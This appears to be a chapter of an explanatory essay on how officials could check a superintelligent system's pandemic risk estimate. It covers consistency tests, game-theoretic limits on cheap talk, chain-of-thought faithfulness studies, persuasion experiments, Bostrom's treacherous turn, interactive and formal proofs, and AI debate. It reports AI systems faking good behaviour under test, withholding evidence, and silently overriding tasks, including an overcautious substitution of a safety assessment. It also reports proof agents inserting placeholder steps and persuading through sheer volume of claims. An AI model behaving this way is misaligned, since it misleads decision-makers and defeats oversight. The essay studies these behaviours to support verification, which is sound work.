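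A system may also behave differently when the stakes are real. Metaculus prompts its own bots with a job interview scenario and tells them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A government that wanted early warning of epidemics would probably give its system quite different instructions, and a system's record under one set of instructions may not predict its performance under another. Tournament forecasts also have few consequences, whereas a pandemic warning could lead governments to close airports around the world. A system that cared about the outcome might deliberately behave well during testing and distort its estimate only when a real decision depended on it.

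If the minister closes the airports and no pandemic follows, she will learn almost nothing about whether the warning was right. By the system's own figures, the chance of no pandemic was 97 per cent if the warning was sound, and it was practically 100 per cent if the pathogen never existed. The absence of a pandemic would therefore favour a false alarm by only about 100 to 97.

Warnings that governments ignored would reveal more about the system's accuracy than warnings they acted on. If governments ignored ten independent warnings of 30 per cent each, and the estimates were right, the probability of escaping catastrophe every time would be 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent. Ten such warnings without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence that the system exaggerated. But no responsible government would ignore ten such warnings to test the system. Governments would act on the warnings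 they found most convincing, so the warnings that could still be checked against outcomes would mostly be ones that people had already doubted. Some evidence could arrive sooner, for example if a laboratory isolated a pathogen the system had warned about.

### Testing forecasts before they resolve

We can find some mistakes in a forecast before the outcome is known. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that, when asked, gave a 7 per cent chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for many years, but anyone can now ask the forecaster for the chance that the rate will fall by at least a quarter by the same date. Every halving is also a fall of at least a quarter, so an answer below 7 per cent would show that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

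Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They proposed testing systems whose answers people can no longer grade by looking for answers that can't all be right. In one test, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to forecast sporting records in successive years. Some of its forecasts showed a record improving and then getting worse, which is impossible.

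In the travel-closure example, officials could put related questions to separate copies of the system, so that no copy knew what the others had answered. Suppose one copy gives a 30 per cent chance that the pathogen will kill at least 100 million people within a year, and another gives a 22 per cent chance that it will kill at least 50 million. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, because any pandemic that kills 100 million people also kills 50 million. Somebody could make a certain profit from the contradiction if the copies would bet at their stated odds:

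1. The trader sells the first copy, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if at least 100 million people die.
2. She buys from the second copy, for 22 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if at least 50 million people die.
3. If fewer than 50 million die, neither ticket pays and she keeps the 8 cents. If at least 100 million die, the two payments cancel and she again keeps the 8 cents. If the number is in between, she gains another dollar.

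In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They found that the more consistent AI forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. A failed check is therefore a good reason to doubt a warning, and the minister could run thousands of checks in an afternoon.

A system that passes every consistency check may still be wrong. If the second copy had answered 36 per cent, the contradiction would disappear. But the government's old estimate of 0.1 per cent for 100 million deaths would also pass this check if the government gave 0.2 per cent for 50 million, even though the two pairs of estimates differ by a factor of hundreds. The laws of probability limit how estimates fit together but do very little to determine how high any of them should be. If contaminated sewage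 samples misled the system, the same mistake could affect all its answers without producing a contradiction. The correlation that Paleka and his colleagues found is also less useful here, because it came from forecasters that made many consistency errors, and a superintelligent system could probably avoid nearly all of them.

### Can a probability without a record guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable for governments to use. They distinguish three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. The second is to derive the probability from a well-understood theory. Goodwin and Wright give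 the example of the UK national lottery, in which each set of numbers had a chance of exactly 1 in 13,983,816, whether or not it had ever come up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no such theory of AI catastrophe. The third is personal judgement, but a forecaster's skill at judging extremely rare events is almost impossible to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

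The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how far such judgements differ. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate long-term dangers to humanity, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

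Their short-term records do not settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Two groups can therefore have similar short-term records and still differ about eightfold on a question that nobody can score.

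The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to rely on some estimate. A minister who keeps the airports open because nobody can verify the 30 per cent is acting as if the chance were low, and she has no better record of judging catastrophes than the system has. If she states a number, other people can at least see what she assumes and argue with it. Forecasters have also shown skill on one-off political and economic questions with few close precedents, so judgement has some value even without a record of similar cases. A rough estimate may also be enough. If a precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 per cent, the government need not know whether the true figure is 2 or 30 per cent.

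This reply shows that governments need estimates, but not that the 30 per cent estimate is accurate enough to justify the closure. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Goodwin and Wright reach a similar conclusion about rare events in general, and advise organisations to protect themselves against harm they may fail to predict. Unlike a six-month halt to all international passenger travel, testing sewage at every airport fits that advice, because it would help to detect other diseases even if this pathogen did not exist.

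The argument is also weaker for pandemics than for extinction by AI. Historians can count past pandemics, epidemiologists have tested theories of how infections spread, and a superintelligent system might have a much better theory than theirs. If it did, its estimate of 30 per cent might be as well founded as the odds in a lottery. But the minister cannot see any such theory, and she could not tell from the system's forecasting record whether it had one.

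## Could the system be misleading its audience, and how would that show?

Even if the system has an excellent theory of epidemics, the figure it reports may differ from the one the theory yields. Suppose again that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would put the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent. The system might report 30 per cent because it had made a mistake, its training had biased it towards alarm, or it or its owners wanted the airports closed.

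### Error, learned bias and deceit

Honest errors can make the estimate too high or too low. Contaminated samples from one laboratory could raise it to 30 per cent, while faulty equipment in another could hide a real outbreak and lower it. Such errors do not depend on who would profit from a closure, and fresh samples from a different laboratory would often expose them.

A bias learned in training shifts the system's estimates in the same direction every time. Suppose the trainers used the Brier score but multiplied the penalty by ten whenever the disaster happened, for fear of missing one. The altered score no longer rewards honest reporting, and a system that believes the probability is *q* does best, on average, by answering 10*q*/(1 + 9*q*). If it believed the probability was 4 per cent, it would report 29 per cent with no intention of misleading anybody. Officials who knew about the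 penalty could undo its effect by dividing the reported odds by ten. Officials who did not know might still notice that the system's forecasts of ordinary outbreaks ran too high. Until somebody corrected the bias, the system would also raise more false alarms, which would make each warning less useful.

A deceiver may leave no such trail, because it can lie about the pandemic alone. It could even report the 30 per cent truthfully but claim that the closure would cut the risk to 3 per cent when the true figure was 25, or leave out that testing passengers on arrival would do nearly as well. The deceiver might also be the operator. A company that sells disease surveillance could instruct an honest system to dwell on the worst case, or edit its answer before the minister saw it. Officials might catch the editing if they could question the system without going through the company, but that would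 not help if the system itself were lying.

A system that deceives nobody may still give poor advice. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes systems that scheme against people from systems that are not aligned or competent enough to do good work where nobody can check it. It recommends deferring first to systems no more capable than top human experts, partly because they are easier to oversee. The system in the travel-closure example is far more capable than that.

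Learned biases can be hard to see even in a model's own account of its reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from their task without saying so, and attributes this to alignment training, which developers use to try to make models safe and helpful. OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly wrote about the structure of the documents it was given and never mentioned that it was overriding the task. A Claude model replaced the task with a safety assessment. Its reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who had not seen the original instruction could not have detected the change. Similarly, a system that a government asked for the most accurate probability might give the most prudent one instead, with an explanation that read like careful epidemiology.

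### Messages that cost nothing

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert whose interests differ from hers. They studied what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that take the sender no effort and that the listener cannot check. A risk estimate of 30 per cent, given without its calculations, is close to cheap talk.

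In their standard example, the expert knows a number *x*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker does not know *x* and chooses an action *y* after hearing the expert's message. Her loss is (*y* − *x*)², so she wants *y* to equal *x*. The expert's loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)², so he wants *y* to equal *x* + *b*. Both know the bias *b*. For example, *x* could be the severity of a threat and *y* the strictness of the travel rules, in which case an adviser who gains from strict rules has a positive *b*.

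If the minister believed exact reports, the adviser would overstate *x*. She would learn to discount what he told her, and he would exaggerate further. Only vaguer messages can remain believable. Suppose the adviser says "low" when *x* is below some cut-off *c* and "high" when it is above:

1. On hearing "low", the minister chooses the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. On hearing "high", she chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2.
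2. An adviser who sees *x* exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, or he would use the words differently. His preferred action, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses.
3. Solving for the cut-off gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and no finer set of messages would be believable. The adviser may know *x* to ten decimal places, but he can only convey whether it is above 0.3. When *b* reaches 1/4, the cut-off falls to zero, the "low" message disappears, and no information passes. The minister then does best to ignore him and choose 1/2, as she would have done without an adviser. The adviser is also worse off, on average, than if he could commit to telling the truth.

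The figure of 1/4 depends on this example's assumptions, and real catastrophes are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the adviser in the model already knows everything, so greater intelligence would not make him more believable. The minister's problem is harsher in one respect, because she must either close the airports or leave them open. A system that wanted them closed regardless of the facts would report whatever figure got them closed, so its 30 per cent would not be evidence of the risk. But if a system known to gain from closures advised against one, she would have good reason to believe it.

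A warning is more credible if lying is risky for the system. Developers could retrain or shut down a system that they caught in a lie, and the fear of losing future influence might keep it honest. But this lie would be unusually safe, since a closure would leave almost no way to tell whether the warning was right. The minister may not know *b* either, because nobody can look up what a superintelligent system wants the way she can find out what the company sells.

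### When silence counts against the system

Cheap talk is the worst case, in which the listener can't check anything. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied the opposite case, in which the sender can freely prove what he knows and can hide evidence but not forge it.

Suppose the minister knows that the system has evidence it could show her. Read fairly, that evidence would support a probability of 50, 30, 10 or 1 per cent, and before seeing it she thinks these equally likely. The system is trying to make her estimate as high as possible. If she assumed the average, about 23 per cent, whenever the system withheld its evidence, a system with evidence for 50 or 30 per cent would do better to show it. Withholding would then imply 10 or 1 per cent, an average of 5.5, so a system with evidence for 10 per cent would show it too. Only a system with evidence for 1 per cent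 would have no reason to show it. So if a system claims 30 per cent but withholds evidence it could freely show, the minister should assume that the evidence supports only 1 per cent.

This reasoning fails if disclosure is dangerous. Publishing the pathogen's genetic sequence, for example, might help somebody build it. Suppose the system would take that risk only if disclosure raised the minister's estimate by more than 25 percentage points. It would still reveal evidence for 50 per cent, but not evidence for 30. Silence could then mean 30, 10 or 1 per cent, and the minister should use the average, about 14 per cent.

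The reasoning also breaks down if she does not know whether the system has any evidence it could show her. Suppose again that the system loses nothing by disclosing, but there is an even chance that it has no evidence in a form she could use, however great the real danger. A system with weak evidence can then stay silent and pass for one with no usable evidence. By the same steps as before, silence should leave her estimate at 17 per cent instead of 1. Superintelligent systems may often lack evidence people can use, since their calculations may be too large to follow or depend on concepts that people lack.

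The minister therefore needs to know whether the system is unable or unwilling to explain its forecast. If the operator fears misuse of the genetic sequence, she can offer to have a few cleared virologists read it in a secure room. If the operator still refuses, the danger of publication was not the only reason for withholding it. She could also compare subjects. A system that explains equally complicated forecasts of grain prices, but says that its pandemic forecast is beyond human understanding, is probably withholding something. A simulation of several billion travellers may be too big for anyone to read, but some parts of any calculation are small, and the system can still list the sewage plants where it found the signals and the dates of the samples.

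A patient, deceptive system could pretend to be equally incapable on every subject. Its owners might replace it because it would be less useful, but they might also conclude that superintelligent systems just have those limits.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many AI models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this were a true record of how the model reached its answer, a bias or a lie might be visible in it. However, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) recounts 2023 experiments by Turpin, Lanham and their colleagues which showed that the chain of thought is often a rationalisation after the fact.

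Later researchers have mostly tested this with planted hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. Each model first answered a question without help. It then saw the question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and its written reasoning ought to have acknowledged this. Young collected 10,276 such switches and had another AI model judge the reasoning. Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, with a range from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

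| Hint | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

In 2025 Chen and colleagues, using the same kinds of hint, had reported much lower rates, of 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge was more generous. A different method of judging raised his overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Because the rates vary so much with the method, they cannot be used to tell whether models are becoming more candid.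 In both studies, though, models often left out something that had changed their answer.

Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), investigates this gap and cites other work in which models settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for show. A minister who receives a summary should therefore ask for the reasoning as well.

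By late 2026 the hint test had become harder to use because newer models follow misleading hints less often and several companies release only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own assessment and concerns later behaviour rather than the causes of an answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* reports that probes, simple programs that read this activity, have predicted the use of hints at least as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

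Officials could borrow the design of the hint experiments without seeing the calculation. They could give separate copies of the system identical data, but tell half that the operator would earn billions from a closure. Whether a pathogen exists does not depend on who would profit, so the two groups should give the same probability. If the estimates differed and the explanations never mentioned the money, the explanations would be incomplete. There are stronger ways to check the reasoning of a source that may be dishonest, and a superintelligent system might well recognise this one as a test.

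### Persuasion against experts

The decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the adviser's bias and discounts his advice perfectly, but real people are easier to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes messaging with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

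The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they did well against the AI. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

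The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that somebody was making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) finds similar support in earlier studies for the power of factual detail, but conflicting results on tailoring messages to the individual.

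The study compared AI with expert persuaders but tested them on ordinary online participants, so it does not show that AI can persuade epidemiologists. Its closest evidence is that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The effects also faded, with the AI's shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. This fading would do little to protect a minister who had to decide within days.

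She should give little weight to how convinced she feels after talking to the system, since a large volume of claims can convince people whether or not the claims are true. It would be sensible to insist on short written answers, with time for her advisers to look up each claim before the next. This would remove the one advantage that the experiment identified, with little downside. It would not stop the system from lying, though, and a superintelligent system might persuade by means other than volume.

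### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

A system might pass all of these tests because it is honest, or it might have hostile aims and be waiting for a chance to act on them. Bostrom calls the second possibility the treacherous turn. Such a system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and reveals its aims only when nobody can resist. A false warning that led governments to halt travel could be such a moment, and the system would have spent years making accurate influenza forecasts to prepare for it.

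*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the legal scholar Danaher, compares this argument with one from the philosophy of religion. Atheists have long argued that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, such as a deer burning to death unseen in a forest fire. The suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and such a God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably", arguing that human minds are so limited compared with God's that people have no idea what reasons he might have.

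Bostrom rejects a similar inference. His critics propose testing a system in a closed environment and releasing it once it has behaved well for long enough. He answers that a superintelligent system may have plans its testers cannot understand, so its good behavior is poor evidence that it is harmless. Both arguments appeal to a far greater intelligence to rule out ordinary observation as evidence.

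Critics of sceptical theism think it proves too much. A believer who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should apparently wonder whether God has a hidden reason for the suffering, and whether it would be wrong to help. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg adds that if God may have reasons beyond human understanding, he may have reasons to lie, and believers could not trust scripture. Wielenberg's objection applies directly to the minister, who has to decide whether to believe a message from a mind much greater than hers.

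Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. The first is that the treacherous turn may be absurd. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people rightly act as if it will. Refusing to learn anything from an AI system's good behaviour may be the same excessive doubt, applied only to machines. The second is that Bostrom may be right, in which case people should be much more frightened than he is, stop AI research altogether and hope that no existing system is already pretending. Danaher even wondered whether IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be doing so. In a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he reports Kaj Sotala's objection that people know enough about how such systems work to rule this out. Danaher concedes that he pushed the point too far, but maintains that nobody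 knows what the first signs of deception in a more advanced system would look like.

The comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom. Nobody has suggested a reason why the sun should stop rising, whereas Bostrom gives a motive for the system to change its behaviour and predicts when it would do so. People already reason this way about swindlers, who often pay their first investors promptly. Danaher himself notes another difference, which supports the more worrying conclusion. If God made everything, then everything people observe is some evidence of his character, but testers see an AI system only in conditions they have set up.

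How strongly good behaviour suggests honesty depends on how often a deceptive system would behave just as well. If honest systems always pass a test and deceptive ones pass nine times in ten, a pass favours honesty by 10 to 9, which is weak evidence. If deceptive systems always pass too, a pass is evidence of neither honesty nor deception, and the minister should be exactly as suspicious as she was before the test. Catching the system in a lie would still be informative, because an honest system has no reason to lie. Sotala's objection matters here too, since evidence about how developers built and trained a system does not depend on its good behaviour.

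A minister who suspects deceit also cannot simply believe the opposite of what she hears, because a system that wanted a pandemic to spread could issue a clumsy warning so that she would dismiss it. If she gives the warning no weight, she is back at her earlier estimate of 0.1 per cent. But the system has also told her which sewage plants to look at, and she can send somebody to take new samples whether or not she trusts it.

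## How can reasoning be checked by people who could not have produced it?

New samples might show whether the sewage is unusual, but the minister would also want somebody to check the reasoning that led from the sewage to the 30 per cent estimate. No epidemiologist could have produced that reasoning, but one might still be able to check it, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Anyone who is told the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it in a minute by multiplying, even if they don't trust the person who told them.

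Those two numbers are a certificate, which is evidence that lets a weaker party confirm a result it could not have found. A formal proof that a computer can check is another. Some true claims have no known short certificate, but a verifier can sometimes check them by questioning the party that makes them.

### Questioning a prover that might lie

In the 1980s the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a standard example involving two networks of dots joined by lines. The networks have the same structure if relabelling the dots of one can make its lines match the other's, and a prover can show this by giving the relabelling. Showing that they differ is harder, because it means ruling out every relabelling, and networks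 of 50 dots have about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

The verifier can test the claim that they differ as follows:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. She relabels its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which network she started with.
4. She repeats the test with a new toss and a new relabelling.

If the two networks differ in structure, a powerful prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they have the same structure, the shuffled network could have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited intelligence can only guess. A lying prover has a 1/2 chance of passing each round and a 1/2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing 20. The verifier has to keep her coin tosses secret, but she doesn't have to trust the prover. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the networks differ without learning how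 the prover tells them apart.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. An interactive proof could therefore, in principle, check the arithmetic in the travel-closure example, such as the claim that 30 per cent of the possible runs of a given epidemic model end with 100 million deaths. But answering the verifier's questions might take the prover more computation than is feasible.

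Officials could also use the same design to test one of the system's observations. Suppose it claims that traces of the pathogen first appeared at one sewage plant in March. Officials could toss a coin to choose a stored sample from before or after March, remove the date and ask the system which period it came from. If the earlier and later samples were indistinguishable, the system would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Success would show that the samples differ, though the cause might only be the weather or the laboratory's chemicals.

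### The planar unit distance problem

The Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026 is a good case for comparing certificates, because several groups checked the same result in different ways. The planar unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number is *n* raised to a power that gets closer to 1 as *n* grows. His own arrangement of points can be understood through the Gaussian integers, a number system. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the model replaced these with more complicated number systems that create many more unit distances, so that the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

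In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a short, simplified version of the proof, and the power they calculate explicitly is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Nobody could confirm the disproof by drawing the points and counting, so people had to check the argument itself.

The nine people named did not each check the proof independently. OpenAI asked one of them, Daniel Litt, to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Another, Timothy Gowers, writes that he lacks the background to assess it in detail. Victor Wang says checking went fairly smoothly because the argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to work through a longer one. The checkers could also almost have produced the proof themselves. Melanie Matchett Wood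 believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if asked to spend as much time looking for one. The minister's epidemiologists would be much further from being able to produce a superintelligent system's reasoning.

The mathematicians could check the proof without knowing why the model made each choice. The model used one family of number systems where a slightly simpler family would have worked, and Alon and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The proof is still valid because that depends only on the written argument.

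A formal proof can be checked by a program instead of a person. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper, describes the benefits of putting its argument into Lean, one such program. Lean tests whether the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem relies on. Such checks are valuable because AI systems produce many bad proofs. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier search by Google DeepMind in which only 6.5 per cent of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct".

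Zhang and colleagues built a team of AI agents that translates whole research papers into Lean. It succeeded with seven theorems from two papers, and found and repaired a gap in one published proof. It failed with the unit distance problem. Lean's mathematical library lacks most of the number theory that the proof needs, and the project's rules forbade the agents from assuming missing results. The agents instead represented a number system by a dummy record and filled in a crucial step with placeholder values. Lean accepted these pieces because they were formally correct, but they proved nothing about actual number systems. The work then stalled because later steps needed the actual objects, and the agents never reached the theorem.

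A team at the company Logical Intelligence got further by letting its system state its assumptions. The team's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a 33,087-line Lean proof that assumes two results from the 1960s without proving them. The system began with about 30 such assumptions and reduced them to two. Mathematicians then checked that the problem and the two results meant the same in Lean as in English. After the first attempt, Kevin Buzzard found errors in how the system had stated the two results. Such errors matter because a proof that depends on a false hypothesis doesn't establish its conclusion, even if a computer has checked every step.

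*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a shorter formal proof, 14,831 lines long, that assumes the same two results. The two proofs therefore support each other on everything except those results. A later paper in theoretical computer science, *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026), builds on Logical Intelligence's proof, so one of the paper's own lemmas depends on both assumed results and a third assumption.

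One way to avoid extra assumptions is to prove a weaker result. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a complete formal version of a one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge. It refutes the exact formula that Erdős proposed in 1946, but does not show that the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. According to a companion page on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, readers need to inspect only one short file, which states the theorem. A separate program confirms that the long proof establishes exactly that statement. Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* set the stronger result as a public challenge. The repository *Erdos90*, by plby, offers what it describes as a formal proof of OpenAI's counterexample, but does not state whether that proof relies on extra assumptions.

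| Check | What it established | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alon and colleagues | The full result, in a form that number theorists can follow | The specialists who worked through the details |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing about the conjecture | Not applicable |
| Logical Intelligence; *Beyond the Library* | The full result follows from two older theorems | The two theorems, and the translation into Lean |
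| Reservoir | A weaker result, from Lean's standard axioms alone | The short file that states the theorem |

### Why a risk estimate is not a theorem

The minister might ask the system for a Lean proof of its 30 per cent estimate. Park proposes something similar for all consequential AI reasoning. Developers would have to put the claims on which a decision depends into a form that a machine can check. Such a proof could almost completely settle the arithmetic, which is one part of the warning, and would give her a list of everything the calculation assumes.

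A proof checker such as Lean could not show whether the system's assumptions are true. Suppose the system assumes that each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and stays contagious for ten days. Each case then leads to three more, and the outbreak grows. If people are contagious for only two days, each case leads to 0.6 more, and the outbreak dies out. Lean would accept both derivations, because each conclusion follows from its assumptions. Only evidence from patients could show which assumption is right, and no doctor has found an infected patient.

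The two assumptions in Logical Intelligence's proof were old theorems that Buzzard could look up in a textbook. A pandemic calculation might depend on thousands of assumptions about how a new pathogen spreads and how frightened people behave, and no textbook contains them. Some would be probabilities, because deriving a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe from sewage data requires assuming how likely such a pathogen was before the data arrived and how likely the same data would be without it.

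A formal statement may also not mean what it seems to mean. Zhang and colleagues describe a theorem that a certain infinite sum stays below a limit. Lean's library assigns 0 to any infinite sum that has no value, so the formal version held even for sums that grow forever. The agents noticed this and added the missing condition. A pandemic model that recorded missing death reports as zero deaths could likewise lead to a valid proof that a region was safe. Someone who understands epidemics would have to read the definitions, but not the proof.

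### Proving which calculation took place

If the operator keeps the model and the data secret, officials may wonder whether the 30 per cent came from the system at all. Cryptographers can answer this without making the operator disclose either. The method combines commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else:

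1. The operator uses the model and the data to compute two short strings of characters, and publishes them. The strings do not reveal the model or the data, but the operator cannot later substitute a different model or different data without detection.
2. The system calculates its estimate.
3. The operator's computers construct a proof that the committed model, run on the committed data, gives exactly this output.
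4. A government computer checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model.

It is already possible to prove that a fairly large model was run correctly. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their method, zkLLM, could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had been run correctly. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes.

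In the travel-closure example, such a proof would expose an operator who had changed 3 per cent to 30 before the minister saw the answer. If the operator had committed to the same model years earlier, the proof would also show that the warning came from the model with the good influenza forecasts. Officials should ask to see the instructions given to the system, even if the patients' records stay hidden, because otherwise they could not tell whether it had been instructed to report the worst case.

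The proof does not show whether the model is right. A program that answered "30 per cent" to every question would pass, and so would an excellent model that had received contaminated samples. The test with the two networks works however clever the prover is, but most practical proofs of computation are secure only because nobody knows how to solve certain mathematical problems quickly. A superintelligent system might know how, or might find a mistake in the software that checks the proof. Officials could reduce the risk from software mistakes by using several checking programs written by different people, much as Logical Intelligence ran its proof through two.

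### Debate and AI-assisted judging

Many parts of a forecast, such as how travellers would react to a closure, are disputed by experts and can't be proved. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate such questions before a human judge. Each system tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

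A debate can also reduce a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose one copy of the system defends the 30 per cent estimate and another attacks it. The attacker says the estimate depends too heavily on samples from one laboratory. The defender replies that three laboratories found the same signal. The attacker answers that all three used chemicals from the same batch. A judge who cannot follow the epidemic model can still call the laboratories and ask about the chemicals.

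The best-known positive result comes from a 2024 study in which Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read. Participants chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after following a debate between two AI models that had the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The minister would have nothing like those marked quotations if the data stayed secret.

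Other results are less encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence on debate as mixed, with debate helping only when the debaters know something the judge does not. That condition clearly holds in the travel-closure example. The paper also notes that CriticGPT, an AI model that points out flaws in another model's work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did not beat the AI alone.

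Jain and colleagues ran their own experiment on a different way of combining people with AI. They took 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. They compared every verdict with one from carefully chosen human raters:

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
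| AI, with people judging the cases where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

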